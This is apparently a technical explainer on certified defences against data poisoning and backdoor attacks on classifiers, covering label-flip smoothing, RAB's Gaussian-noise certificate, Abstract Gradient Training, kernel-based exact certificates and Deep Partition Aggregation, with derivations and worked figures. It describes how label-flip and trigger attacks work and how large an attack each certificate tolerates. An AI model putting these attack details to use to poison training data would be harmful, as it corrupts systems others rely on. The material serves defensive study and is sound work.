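The proof requires the weights to stay the same when labels flip, so the features must not be learned from labels that an attacker could have changed. For the digits 1 and 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues took their features from a network trained on the other eight digits. For full MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used methods that ignore labels. However, they choose λ using a noise estimate that depends on the training labels, so an attacker's flips would shift λ and therefore the weights. The effect is probably small, but a strict guarantee needs a λ chosen without using the labels.

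Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that the method defends against clean-label attacks, arguing that altering an image until it no longer fits its label amounts to altering the label. The derivation doesn't establish this, because altering an image changes X and therefore the weights, which the proof holds fixed.

### The certified figures from 2020

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran tests on five datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, Dogfish (ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish) and IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives certified accuracy at one noise level for each dataset.

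| Dataset | Training examples | q | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | Most flips listed | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 40.9% at 2,000 | 50% |
| MNIST, all digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% | 17.1% at 500 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% at 400 | 10% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% | 32.7% at 150 | 50% |
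| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8% | 59.8% | 53.9% | 44.1% at 300 | 50% |

These numbers are much larger than a radius of two pixels or labels, but they cover a much weaker attacker, who cannot change any pixels. The last column also shows that some of them mean little. On the reviews, the certificates at 100 flips are barely better than always giving the same answer, and at 300 flips they are worse. The review figures are also imprecise. All seven that Rosenfeld and colleagues list for q = 0.01 correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 102, which suggests that they certified only a small sample of the 25,000 test reviews.

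To measure what the defence gained, they attacked undefended networks with a fairly crude label-flipping method, aimed at one test image at a time. On Dogfish, 23 flips or fewer were enough to make the network misclassify more than 99 per cent of the test images, whereas the defended classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent against 23 flips. On the ones and sevens, the comparison depended on the number of flips. After 100 flips, the undefended network got 91.6 per cent right, slightly more than the 89.2 per cent certified for the defended one. After 500, it got 46.7 per cent right, against a certified 74.7 per cent. A better attack would lower the undefended figures, so the defence may help more than this comparison suggests.

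The best noise level varied greatly with the number of flips and the dataset. On the ones and sevens, q = 0.475 makes the labels almost random. It gave a certified accuracy of only 72.9 per cent at one flip, but 63.8 per cent at 2,000, compared with 40.9 per cent for q = 0.3. The harder datasets generally needed far less noise. At the level used for Dogfish, about 84 per cent of random draws flip none of the 1,800 labels, so the smoothed classifier is nearly the same as the ordinary one.

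### Exact answers for label flips

A least-squares classifier may not need smoothing. When there are two classes and the score is a fixed weighted sum of labels, one can rank the labels by how far flipping each would push the score towards the other class. Flipping them in that order until the score crosses ½ gives the exact number of flips required. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this ranking to attack their own defence. On the ones and sevens, accuracy under the attack stayed within ten percentage points of the certified accuracy, and they attribute the gap to the looseness of the Chernoff bound.

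Later work has pursued exact certificates for neural networks. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) object that Rosenfeld and colleagues' method works only for linear classifiers, and that certificates which treat the base classifier as a black box are overly conservative. They use the known result that training a network with infinitely wide layers on a regression loss gives the same predictions as kernel regression, a relative of least squares whose score is also a weighted sum of the training labels. An earlier exact method based on wide networks could handle only a few hundred training examples because its worst-case computing time grew too quickly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' version runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows at a manageable rate, and it can be applied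 to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The exactness holds only for an idealised model, because no real network is infinitely wide. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use a method that tracks how far poisoning could move the network's parameters during training. They report that its guarantees are very loose and can become empty after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

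## Computing certified accuracy from sampled training runs

The thresholds in the previous section assume that the defender knows p, the top label's share of the votes. The defender can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, because that would require training a model on every possible noisy version of the data, and a list of 79,284 black-or-white entries has 2^79,284 of them. The defender instead trains models on a random sample of noisy versions and allows for the chance that the sample overstates p.

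### From votes to a percentage

Wang and colleagues use the sampling procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed to defend against evasion attacks. The defender first chooses the number of models, N, and an error rate, α, such as 0.001.

1. Draw N noisy copies of the training set.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. For each test image, draw N noisy versions and give one to each model. Each model's answer is one vote.
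4. Count the votes. The label with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's answer.
5. Convert that label's count, k, into a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α.
6. Find the largest radius whose threshold is below this bound.
7. Abstain if the bound is not above one half.
8. Work out the certified rate and the certified accuracy from the answers and radii of all the test images.

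Papers differ on step 7. Wang and colleagues return the most common label and do not describe any abstention. In Weber and colleagues' algorithm, the defender also enters the size of the attack to guard against, and the classifier abstains whenever the radius is smaller than that size, so users see only certified answers.

Step 5 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of N votes went to the top label, the lower bound is the value of p that solves

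Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i) = α, with the sum running from i = k to N.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i votes out of N, so the left side is the probability of getting k or more votes for the label when its true share is p. If the true share were smaller than p, this probability would be below α. Software usually computes p as the α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1.

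Suppose 9,970 of 10,000 models classify an image as a 1. The observed share is 99.70 per cent, and with α = 0.001 the lower bound is about 99.49 per cent. For β = 0.9, a radius of 2 requires 99.38 per cent and a radius of 3 requires 99.93 per cent, so the image's certified radius is 2.

### One set of models for all test images

The noise on the training set does not depend on the test image, so the same N models can vote on every test image. The defender only needs to draw new noise for each test image. With 1,000 test images and 10,000 models, this reduces the number of training runs from 10 million to 10,000. The defender still needs 10 million predictions, but these take little compute for a small network.

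A defender who trains 100 models and shows each one 100 noisy versions of an image can't count the results as 10,000 votes. The Clopper-Pearson bound requires independent votes, and votes from one model share the same training noise. If that noise flipped some influential labels, all 100 of the model's votes could be wrong together.

### The experiment on ones and sevens

Wang and colleagues used this procedure to get their certified accuracy of 36 per cent at a radius of 2 on 1,000 test images. The base classifier was a two-layer neural network, and each image received 10,000 votes.

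With 10,000 votes, the lower bound exceeds 99.38 per cent only if at most 38 networks disagree. At least 9,962 networks therefore classified each of the 360 or so certified images correctly, even though each network had been trained on only 100 digits with about a tenth of the pixels and labels flipped. Some of the other 640 or so images may also have been classified correctly. An image that 9,900 networks classified correctly, for example, would count as correct at a radius of 1 but not at 2.

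Wang and colleagues report results for only one noise level and one number of models, so their experiment can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the noise and how much from the limited number of votes. At a radius of 3, though, the result follows from arithmetic alone.

### The ceiling on the radius

When all N votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to pᴺ = α, so the lower bound is α^(1/N). For the experiment on ones and sevens this is

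0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.999309.

A radius of 3 requires a share above 0.999314. Even a unanimous vote falls short of this by about five parts in a million, so the certified accuracy at radius 3 must be zero, regardless of the images or how well the networks learn.

| Radius, r | Vote share required, β = 0.9 | Unanimous votes needed | Dissenting votes allowed in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944444 | 121 | 485 |
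| 2 | 0.993827 | 1,116 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.999314 | 10,069 | out of reach |
| 4 | 0.999924 | about 90,640 | out of reach |

Either training another 69 networks or using a confidence level of 99.89 per cent would have made a radius of 3 possible, but only for images with a unanimous vote. The defender has to choose the number of networks and the confidence level before counting the votes. If the defender sees the votes and then trains more models, or relaxes α until the radius improves, the stated confidence no longer holds.

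Beyond that point, each additional pixel or label multiplies the required number of models by about nine. Stronger noise can raise the ceiling without requiring more models. With β = 0.8, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of 6. But each network would learn from digits with a fifth of their pixels flipped and about 20 of every 100 labels wrong, so unanimous votes would presumably be rare. The ceiling is only the largest radius that the number of votes permits, so a defender can raise it without certifying any more images.

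### What the confidence level covers

The 99.9 per cent confidence level applies to each test image separately. If the defender repeated the whole procedure many times with new noise, the lower bound for a given image would exceed its true vote share in at most one repetition in 1,000. Some of those errors would be harmless, because a bound that is slightly too high often gives the same radius.

With α = 0.001 for each of 1,000 test images, at most one bound will be too high on average, which would change the certified accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. If all the certificates need to be valid at once, the Bonferroni correction sets a stricter standard by dividing α equally among the images. Each image then gets an error rate of 0.000001, and the probability that any bound is wrong is at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001.

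This correction is valid even if the errors on different images are related. They probably are, because the same networks vote on every image, so one unlucky set of networks could inflate many bounds together. The correction has little effect on the result. A radius of 2 would allow 27 dissenting votes instead of 38, and the bound for a unanimous vote would fall from 0.99931 to 0.99862, still well above the 0.99383 required. Wang and colleagues describe the correction but don't state whether they applied it to the 36 per cent.

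Error rates also add when a certificate uses two bounds. Weber and colleagues estimate a lower bound for the top label and an upper bound for the runner-up, each with an error rate of 0.001, so both bounds hold with at least 99.8 per cent confidence.

The confidence level applies to a certificate about the full vote over every possible draw of the noise, and the defender's models are only a sample of that vote. If an image has just reached a radius of 2, its label is guaranteed more than half of the full vote after the two most damaging changes, but possibly only slightly more. A defender who then trained 10,000 new models on the altered data might get a vote too close to call and have to abstain. The certificate would still hold, because the full vote has the same winner, but the user wouldn't get an answer.

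### The cost of sampling

Training takes most of the computation. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1 per cent of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, which is 60 and 50 images respectively.

Smaller ensembles have a lower maximum bound, which limits the radius they can certify. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes give a bound of 0.9931 and 200 give 0.9661. With the noise that Wang and colleagues used, neither ensemble would certify more than a single pixel or label. Weber and colleagues measure the radius differently, as a later section explains, but their curves also stop abruptly at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify.

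The numbers have hardly changed since. In 2026, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with the same α of 0.001. They trained the models in parallel to save time, but still list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation and suggest looking for formulas to replace the sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound for flipped labels is one such formula. Like the others, it depends on knowing something about how the base classifier learns.

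### Exact votes for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase to repeat. It compares the test input with every training example, picks the K most similar and returns the most common label among them. Weber and colleagues showed how to calculate its vote shares exactly when the noise on the training examples is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

Their algorithm first rounds similarity to a fixed number of levels, 200 in the experiments. It then considers every case in which training example i is the last of the K neighbours, at similarity level b. Exactly one of these cases occurs in any draw of the noise, so their probabilities add up to 1. In each case, the other neighbours are the examples more similar than example i. The noise on each example is independent, so the algorithm can calculate the probability of each possible tally of labels among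 the neighbours. Adding up the probabilities of the tallies in which a label wins, across all cases, gives that label's exact share of the vote.

With n training examples, L levels and C classes, the computing time grows in proportion to at most

K^(2+C) × n² × L × C.

The running time doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with the number of classes. For K = 3, the first factor is 81 with two classes and 531,441 with ten. A faster algorithm for K = 1 takes time that grows linearly with n. In the experiments with K = 3, certifying one input took 2.5 seconds, which was two to three times faster than the sampled neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10.

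An exact vote share needs no confidence level, and the certified radius is not limited by the number of samples. Weber and colleagues found that these classifiers kept some certified accuracy at radii where the sampled networks had none. However, they compare raw pixels, which is a poor way to recognise pictures. Among triggered images that had fooled an undefended classifier, their certified accuracy was at most 1.6 per cent on MNIST and 1.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.

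The method did much better on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies. Its certified accuracy there was between 33.3 and 41.7 per cent, depending on the trigger. All three results match simple fractions (4/11, 1/3 and 5/12), so they may be based on very few emails.

### Bounding the training run itself

For neural networks, one alternative is to track everything an attacker could do to the model during a single training run. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* calls this Abstract Gradient Training. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how a small change to each parameter would affect the error (the gradient), and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. Abstract Gradient Training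 does the same but also keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, wide enough to include every value an attacker could have caused.

At the start the two limits are equal, because the attacker has no influence over the initial values. For each batch, the method computes how large or small each example's gradient could be, given the current limits and the tampering that the threat model allows. It then widens the limits by assuming that the attacker has altered the n examples that would push a parameter furthest. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the attacker controls one of them, and tampering can change that example's gradient for some parameter by at most 1. The average gradient can then move by 0.01. If each step changes the parameter by a tenth of the average gradient, the upper and lower limits each move outwards by 0.001. From the next step on, the limits also widen because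 uncertainty in the parameters makes even the clean examples' gradients uncertain.

When training ends, the limits enclose every model that the attacker could have produced. For a test input, the method calculates the lowest possible score for the predicted class and the highest possible score for each of the others. If the predicted class's lowest score is still above the highest scores of the others, the prediction is certified. The method uses no votes or confidence level, and it applies to an ordinary network from an ordinary training run. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the initial parameters and the order of the data.

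The threat model can limit how far the attacker moves the pixels and labels of n examples, or let the attacker add and remove up to n examples of any kind. The second version requires capping the size of each example's gradient during training, since otherwise one extreme example could move the parameters without limit. In both versions, n is a limit per batch, so to guard against ten altered examples in the whole dataset, the defender has to assume that all ten appear in every batch.

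The computation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, a tiny fraction of the time needed to train thousands of models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise the method's guarantees as loose. It picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The looseness accumulates with every training step, so useful guarantees tend to require large batches and short training. The guarantees also get weaker in deeper networks and with more than two classes.

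In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training had a higher certified accuracy than Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing only for small numbers of flips. It never beat Levine and Feizi's method, a vote among 3,000 models that each learn from a separate part of the data. The comparison doesn't favour Abstract Gradient Training, since the task has ten classes.

It did better in an experiment on telling normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The network was first trained on scans without drusen, the rarest of the three abnormalities in the dataset, and only its last layer was then retrained on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. If the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were suspect, a fifth of the drusen scans. Up to that point, the defender could be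 sure that learning from the untrusted scans improved accuracy. The backdoor result was much weaker. When the attacker could also alter the test scan, a change of 0.009 per pixel was enough to push the certified accuracy below 50 per cent even with no poisoned training data, so most of the weakness comes from the network's sensitivity to altered test images.

The limits on the parameters also give guarantees for models that predict a number, where voting among labels does not apply. One experiment bounds the error of a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car.

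### Replacing the network with a kernel

The remaining approach swaps the neural network for a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way. The previous section described how an infinitely wide network trained on a regression loss becomes kernel regression. With a different loss, it becomes a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Its score for a test input t is

y₁α₁Q(t, 1) + … + yₘαₘQ(t, m),

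where yᵢ is the label of training example i, coded as +1 or −1, and Q(t, i) measures how similar the network's design makes t and example i. The sign of the score is the answer. The weights αᵢ come from training, so flipping one label can change all of them. Ranking the labels by their influence, which gives an exact answer for least-squares regression, no longer works.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, write the attack and the training as one optimisation problem. They replace the training step with equations and inequalities that its solution must satisfy, then rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all relationships are linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver looks for the allowed label flips that push the score furthest towards the other class. If these flips don't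 change the score's sign, the prediction is robust, and if they do, the solver has found a successful attack. The rewriting involves no approximation, so the certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network. For a network of finite width, it holds with a probability, over the random initial parameters, that approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

Each labelled example adds three variables that can only be 0 or 1, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore worked with graph data, where often only a few items in a large network are labelled. One of their datasets takes two subject areas from Cora-ML, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, with ten labelled papers in each. When an attacker could flip one of the 20 labels, the most robust network design they tested had a certified accuracy of 79.1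 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent for a plain network that ignores the citations. Because the certificate is exact, this gap is a real difference between the idealised networks. With an inexact certificate, part of it might reflect looser bounds for one design than for the other.

With four flipped labels, the method certified none of the papers when it considered each one separately. When the solver had to find one set of four flips to use against 50 papers at once, more than 40 per cent of the predictions survived for every graph-based design shown. Sabanayagam and colleagues call this share the certified ratio, and it corresponds to the certified rate.

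These certificates cover only changes to labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents a related method for changes to the features of items in a graph, such as the words in a paper, including backdoors that also alter the test item. The method also combines the kernel with a mixed-integer linear program, but Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that its reformulation is not exact, so it may fail to certify some robust predictions. Rose and Oprea also cite a 2026 paper by Gosch and colleagues on attacks that change a graph's labels and links.

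## Deriving a radius that limits the size of a trigger

A radius that counts changed pixels gives a slightly lightened pixel the same weight as one turned from black to white. It suits small, solid triggers better than faint patterns blended into a whole image, which change hundreds of pixels by tiny amounts. The radius in RAB, the defence by Weber and colleagues, limits the total size of the change, however many pixels the attacker alters.

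RAB adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image, leaves the labels unchanged, and takes a vote among N models trained on different noisy copies. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about a third of the pixel values change by more than σ. Weber and colleagues set σ to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. If black is 0 and white is 1, a σ of 0.5 makes the digits very noisy.

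### Measuring a trigger

The size of a trigger is its ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. A trigger that turns one pixel from black to white has length 1, and one that turns a three-by-three square of pixels from black to white has length 3.

Weber and colleagues tested three triggers of length 0.1. One changes a single pixel, another changes four, and the third blends a fixed random pattern into the whole image. All three are faint on a 0 to 1 scale. The table assumes that the changes are spread evenly over the pixels.

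| Trigger of length 0.1 | Change per pixel | Steps on a 256-level grey scale |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Four pixels | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| All 784 pixels of an MNIST image | 0.0036 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the average change is smaller than the smallest step that an ordinary greyscale file can store.

A backdoor attack puts triggers on several training images, so RAB combines the triggers' lengths by adding their squares and taking the square root of the sum. The triggers can differ from image to image. If r images carry the same trigger, the combined length is √r times the length of one trigger. For six images and a trigger of length 0.1, the combined length is about 0.245.

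### From votes to a length

As before, the defender counts the votes for each label and allows for sampling error. This gives a lower bound, p_A, on the top label's share of the full vote and an upper bound, p_B, on the runner-up's share. The formula also uses Φ(z), the probability that a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a position on the curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The certified radius is

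R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

and the prediction cannot change as long as the combined length of the triggers is less than R.

To derive this, we can treat the whole training set as one point in a space with a dimension for every pixel. The noise scatters that point into a round cloud. The triggers move the centre of the cloud by their combined length, L, without changing its shape. Because the cloud is round, the noise at right angles to this movement has the same distribution before and after the attack. Only the position along the line of movement differs, so the problem reduces from millions of dimensions to comparing two one-dimensional bell curves whose centres are L/σ standard deviations apart.

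The proof then assumes the worst base classifier that fits the votes, as it did for discrete noise. This classifier gives the top label on everything up to some boundary along the line, and the attack pushes the cloud towards that boundary. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre, so after the attack the top label's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ).

The runner-up gains most if its votes all lie at the far end of the line, where the attack is pushing the cloud. Its share then rises to

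Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ).

The top label stays ahead if the first share is larger than the second, which requires L/σ to be less than half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B). Multiplying by σ gives the formula for R.

Suppose σ = 0.5, the top label has at least 90 per cent of the votes and the runner-up has at most 5 per cent. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Triggers with a combined length of 0.5 could reduce the top label's share to 61 per cent and raise the runner-up's to 26 per cent, but the prediction would stay the same. At a length of 0.73, both shares could be 43 per cent. If the defender knew only that the other labels had at most 10 per cent between them, the radius would be 0.64, so estimating the runner-up's share separately is worthwhile when there are many classes.

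### What 1,000 models can certify

With 1,000 models and an error rate of 0.001, a unanimous vote gives p_A = 0.9931 and p_B = 0.0069. These correspond to positions of 2.46 and −2.46 on the bell curve, so the largest possible radius is 2.46σ, or 1.23 for σ = 0.5 and 0.49 for σ = 0.2. If r images carry the same trigger, dividing the radius by √r gives the size of the largest trigger the defender can certify against.

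| Images with the trigger, r | Longest trigger, σ = 0.5 | Longest trigger, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 151 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 6,000 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

A trigger of length 0.1 is therefore certifiable in at most 151 training images at σ = 0.5 and 24 at σ = 0.2. For ImageNette, where Weber and colleagues trained only 200 models, the limit is 13 images. A trigger that turns one pixel from black to white is certifiable in one image at σ = 0.5 and in none at σ = 0.2. The three-by-three white square is too large to certify even in a single image.

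Training more models helps only a little. The largest radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.23 to 1.60 with 10,000 unanimous models, and to 1.91 with 100,000. Doubling σ would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but the models would agree less often, as with discrete noise.

Because the limit depends on the square root of the number of poisoned images, a fourfold increase in that number halves the permitted trigger rather than quartering it. This still becomes a serious problem for large training sets. In the MNIST experiment, Weber and colleagues put the trigger on 10 per cent of the training images. They fine-tuned their pretrained network on only 60 images, so the attack presumably altered about six. The combined length of those triggers is 0.245, well within the maximum. Even if all the remaining votes went to one other label, a p_A of 69 per cent would be enough for a certificate.

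If an attacker put the same trigger on 10 per cent of the full 60,000 images, the combined length would be 7.7. A certificate at σ = 0.5 would then require that no more than about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ of the votes go against the top label, and no practical amount of sampling could establish that. With 1,000 models, the defender could certify only triggers up to 0.016 long, equivalent to changing one pixel by four grey levels. The RAB certificate is therefore much more useful for fine-tuning a trusted model on a few untrusted images than for training from scratch on a large dataset. *BagFlip* goes further, concluding that neither this method nor the earlier one by Wang and colleagues can construct effective certificates.

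Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the defender needs upper limits on the trigger's length and the number of poisoned images to apply the certificate. Without these limits, the defender can still use the smoothed classifier but has no certificate.

### Which two predictions are equal

Write D for the training set without the trigger patterns but with the labels as the attacker left them. Let Δ stand for all the patterns that the attacker added to the training images, Ω for the trigger on the test image x, and g for the smoothed classifier. When the combined length of Δ is less than R, the theorem guarantees that

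g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x + Ω, D).

The two models that the certificate compares are trained with the same labels. Suppose an attacker takes six images of a 1, adds a faint dot to each and relabels them as 0. The certificate compares the model trained on these images with one trained on the same images without the dots, still labelled 0. Six wrong labels out of 60 could by themselves make both models classify a new 1 as a 0, and the certificate would still be valid.

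Weber and colleagues sometimes describe the comparison more favourably, as one with a model trained on the clean training set. This is accurate for a clean-label backdoor, where the attacker doesn't change the labels, but the theorem doesn't support it for attacks that do. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still harm the system, and suggest a combined defence against triggers and label flipping as future work. Wang and colleagues' certificate already covers both, though only for very small attacks.

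The test image is also the same on both sides, with the trigger on it. A user might expect a different promise, namely that adding the trigger to an image leaves the prediction unchanged:

g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x, D + Δ).

RAB doesn't guarantee this. Ω could hide part of the digit, or it could be an adversarial example, which works without any poisoning. The certificate rules out only the extra effect of planting the pattern in the training images, but it holds however large the trigger on the test image is.

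Both points affect the certified rate more than the certified accuracy. If the false labels alone are enough to make the classifier answer 0, a triggered image of a 1 can count towards the certified rate even though the attacker got the answer he wanted. It doesn't count towards the certified accuracy, which requires the correct label.

### Adding noise to the test image

A model trained only on noisy images tends to do badly on clean ones, which was a serious problem in the experiments. Weber and colleagues therefore add noise to the test images too. After training each model, they compute a hash of the model file with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a number of fixed length. They use this number to seed a random number generator and draw one noise pattern with the same σ as in training. They store the pattern with the model and add it to every test image that the model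 classifies.

The same model file always gives the same hash and therefore the same noise, so adding the noise is part of how that model classifies an image. The theorem applies unchanged because it holds for any base classifier, whichever hash function is used. Different models still have different noise patterns, so no single pattern affects the whole vote.

On ImageNette, this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

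It is less clear why the noise had to be deterministic. Weber and colleagues state that drawing independent noise for the test image leads to a weaker bound, but they don't show the calculation. Their general theorem allows random noise on the test image as well as on the training set. Since the test image is the same on both sides of the comparison, one fresh draw of noise per vote should leave the radius formula unchanged. Fixed noise does have a practical advantage, because an image gets the same answer every time the defender submits it.

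Weber and colleagues also use this result to argue that applying randomised smoothing directly, as Wang and colleagues did, gives poor certificates. The experiment doesn't really test that, because Wang and colleagues' method randomises the test image too. Weber and colleagues also say the earlier paper has no evaluation, although it reports the experiment on ones and sevens.

### Uniform noise

The theorem isn't limited to Gaussian noise, and Weber and colleagues work out a second version in which the noise on each pixel is equally likely to take any value between a and b. The prediction cannot change if

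1 − (p_A − p_B)/2 < the product, over every pixel of every training image, of (1 − |δ|/(b − a)),

where δ is the attacker's change to that pixel. A factor counts as zero if the change is larger than b − a.

The product is the overlap, or the share of noisy training sets that could have come from either the clean or the triggered images. In the worst case, every noisy set that the attack makes impossible was a vote for the top label, and every set that it makes newly possible is a vote for the runner-up. If the overlap is 80 per cent, the top label can lose 20 percentage points and the runner-up can gain 20, so the top label needs a lead of more than 40 points to be safe.

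This version is much weaker. A fair comparison uses uniform noise with the same standard deviation of 0.5, which means a range of width 1.73. With 1,000 unanimous votes, a certificate requires an overlap above 50.7 per cent. Changing one pixel of an image by 0.1 multiplies the overlap by 0.942, so a certificate can cover at most 11 such images, compared with 151 under Gaussian noise. If the attacker spreads a trigger of the same length evenly over all 784 pixels, a single image reduces the overlap to about 20 per cent, so no certificate is possible.

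For small changes, the overlap depends on the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. That sum is much larger for a blended pattern than for a single pixel of the same ℓ2 length, and it grows in proportion to r instead of √r. With uniform noise, a large enough change leaves no overlap at all, and then even a unanimous vote by infinitely many models gives no guarantee, as Weber and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of the paper. They chose Gaussian noise for the experiments because it gives a better radius, and left a fuller comparison of noise distributions to later work.

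### What "tight" means

Weber and colleagues prove that their robustness condition is tight. If an attack violates the condition, some base classifier would produce exactly the vote shares p_A and p_B, but its smoothed prediction would not hold under that attack. No proof that uses only these two vote shares can therefore certify a larger radius for the same noise.

The shares p_A and p_B must be ones that a vote could produce. With two classes, they must add up to 1. With more classes, the votes left over must be few enough to divide among the other labels without any of them overtaking the runner-up.

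The proof constructs the fragile classifier explicitly. For Gaussian noise, this classifier measures how far the noisy training set lies along the direction of the attack, then outputs the top label at one end, the runner-up at the other and any remaining labels in between. The construction is different for every attack, and, as with discrete noise, an ordinary network is unlikely to behave this way.

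Tightness also does not account for how much sampling reduces the radius. If the defender knew that the top label's true share of the vote was 100 per cent, the formula would give an infinite radius, but 1,000 unanimous votes support a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5.

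## Deriving a radius counted in whole training examples

RAB's certificate covers only faint triggers on a few images, because it limits the total size of the attacker's changes. Other certificates limit only the number of examples the attacker adds, deletes or alters, not how much each example changes. Shifting one pixel by a single grey level therefore counts as much towards the limit as replacing the whole image.

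### Voting by parts

Levine and Feizi derive a radius in whole training examples from the fact that an example can't influence a model that never trained on it. In their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the label that gets the most votes from the models. The defender assigns each example to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule for turning data into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number.

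The rule that assigns each example to a part has to depend on that example alone. If the defender assigned examples in order of arrival, an attacker could insert one at the front and shift all the others into different parts, which would change all k models. With the hash function, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. The certified radius is

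(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − t) ÷ 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the leader would. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of classes.

Suppose 50 models give 32 votes to one label, 14 to another and 4 to a third. The lead is 18, so switching nine votes from the leader to the runner-up would produce a tie at 23 votes each. If the leader wins ties, the radius is 9. If the runner-up wins them, nine changes are enough to overturn the answer, so the radius is 8.

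The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every model whose training data he alters. A thousand poisoned images in the same part would change only one vote, but the proof must also cover an attacker who knows the hash function and can send each image to a different part.

The certificate also covers backdoors, with the test image held fixed as in RAB. Unlike RAB's guarantee, it holds when the attacker changes labels as well as pixels.

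The radius can't exceed half the number of parts, k/2, so a large radius needs many parts, which leaves each model less training data. On MNIST, 1,200 parts leave about 50 images per model. The average model classified 77 per cent of test images correctly, and the vote 95.9 per cent. With 3,000 parts, the average model fell to 49.5 per cent, but the vote only to 93.4 per cent. Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images as correct against 448 insertions or deletions with 1,200 parts, and against 509 with 3,000. On CIFAR-10, however, splitting the data further reduced this number, from nine with 50 parts to five with 250.

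Training takes much less computation than with smoothing, because each example is in only one part. The 1,200 MNIST models took about 20 seconds each to train, or less than seven hours in total on one graphics processor.

### Replaced examples and flipped labels

A replaced image counts as two changes because it can alter two parts of the training set, and therefore two votes. A radius of 9 thus covers only four replaced images. Stamping a trigger on six existing images counts as 12 changes, while adding six new images counts as six.

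A flipped label also counts as two changes under this rule. That overcounts for Levine and Feizi's own hash function, which ignores the label and so keeps a relabelled image in the same part. They use this property in a separate version of the defence for attackers who can change only labels. Since these attackers can't alter the images, every model can learn from all the images without labels, and the defender divides only the labels among the parts. The defender sorts the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size. One flip can change only one vote, so the radius is a number of flipped labels.

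The version for the digits 1 and 7 gives each of its 13,007 models only one label, the minimum possible. A clustering algorithm first sorts the images into two groups by appearance. Each model votes for its own label if the test image is in the same group as its labelled image, and for the other digit if not. Every test image has the same radius of 5,952 flips, or 45.8 per cent of the labels. Certified accuracy is 95.5 per cent up to that radius, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues had certified 63.8 per cent at 2,000 flips.

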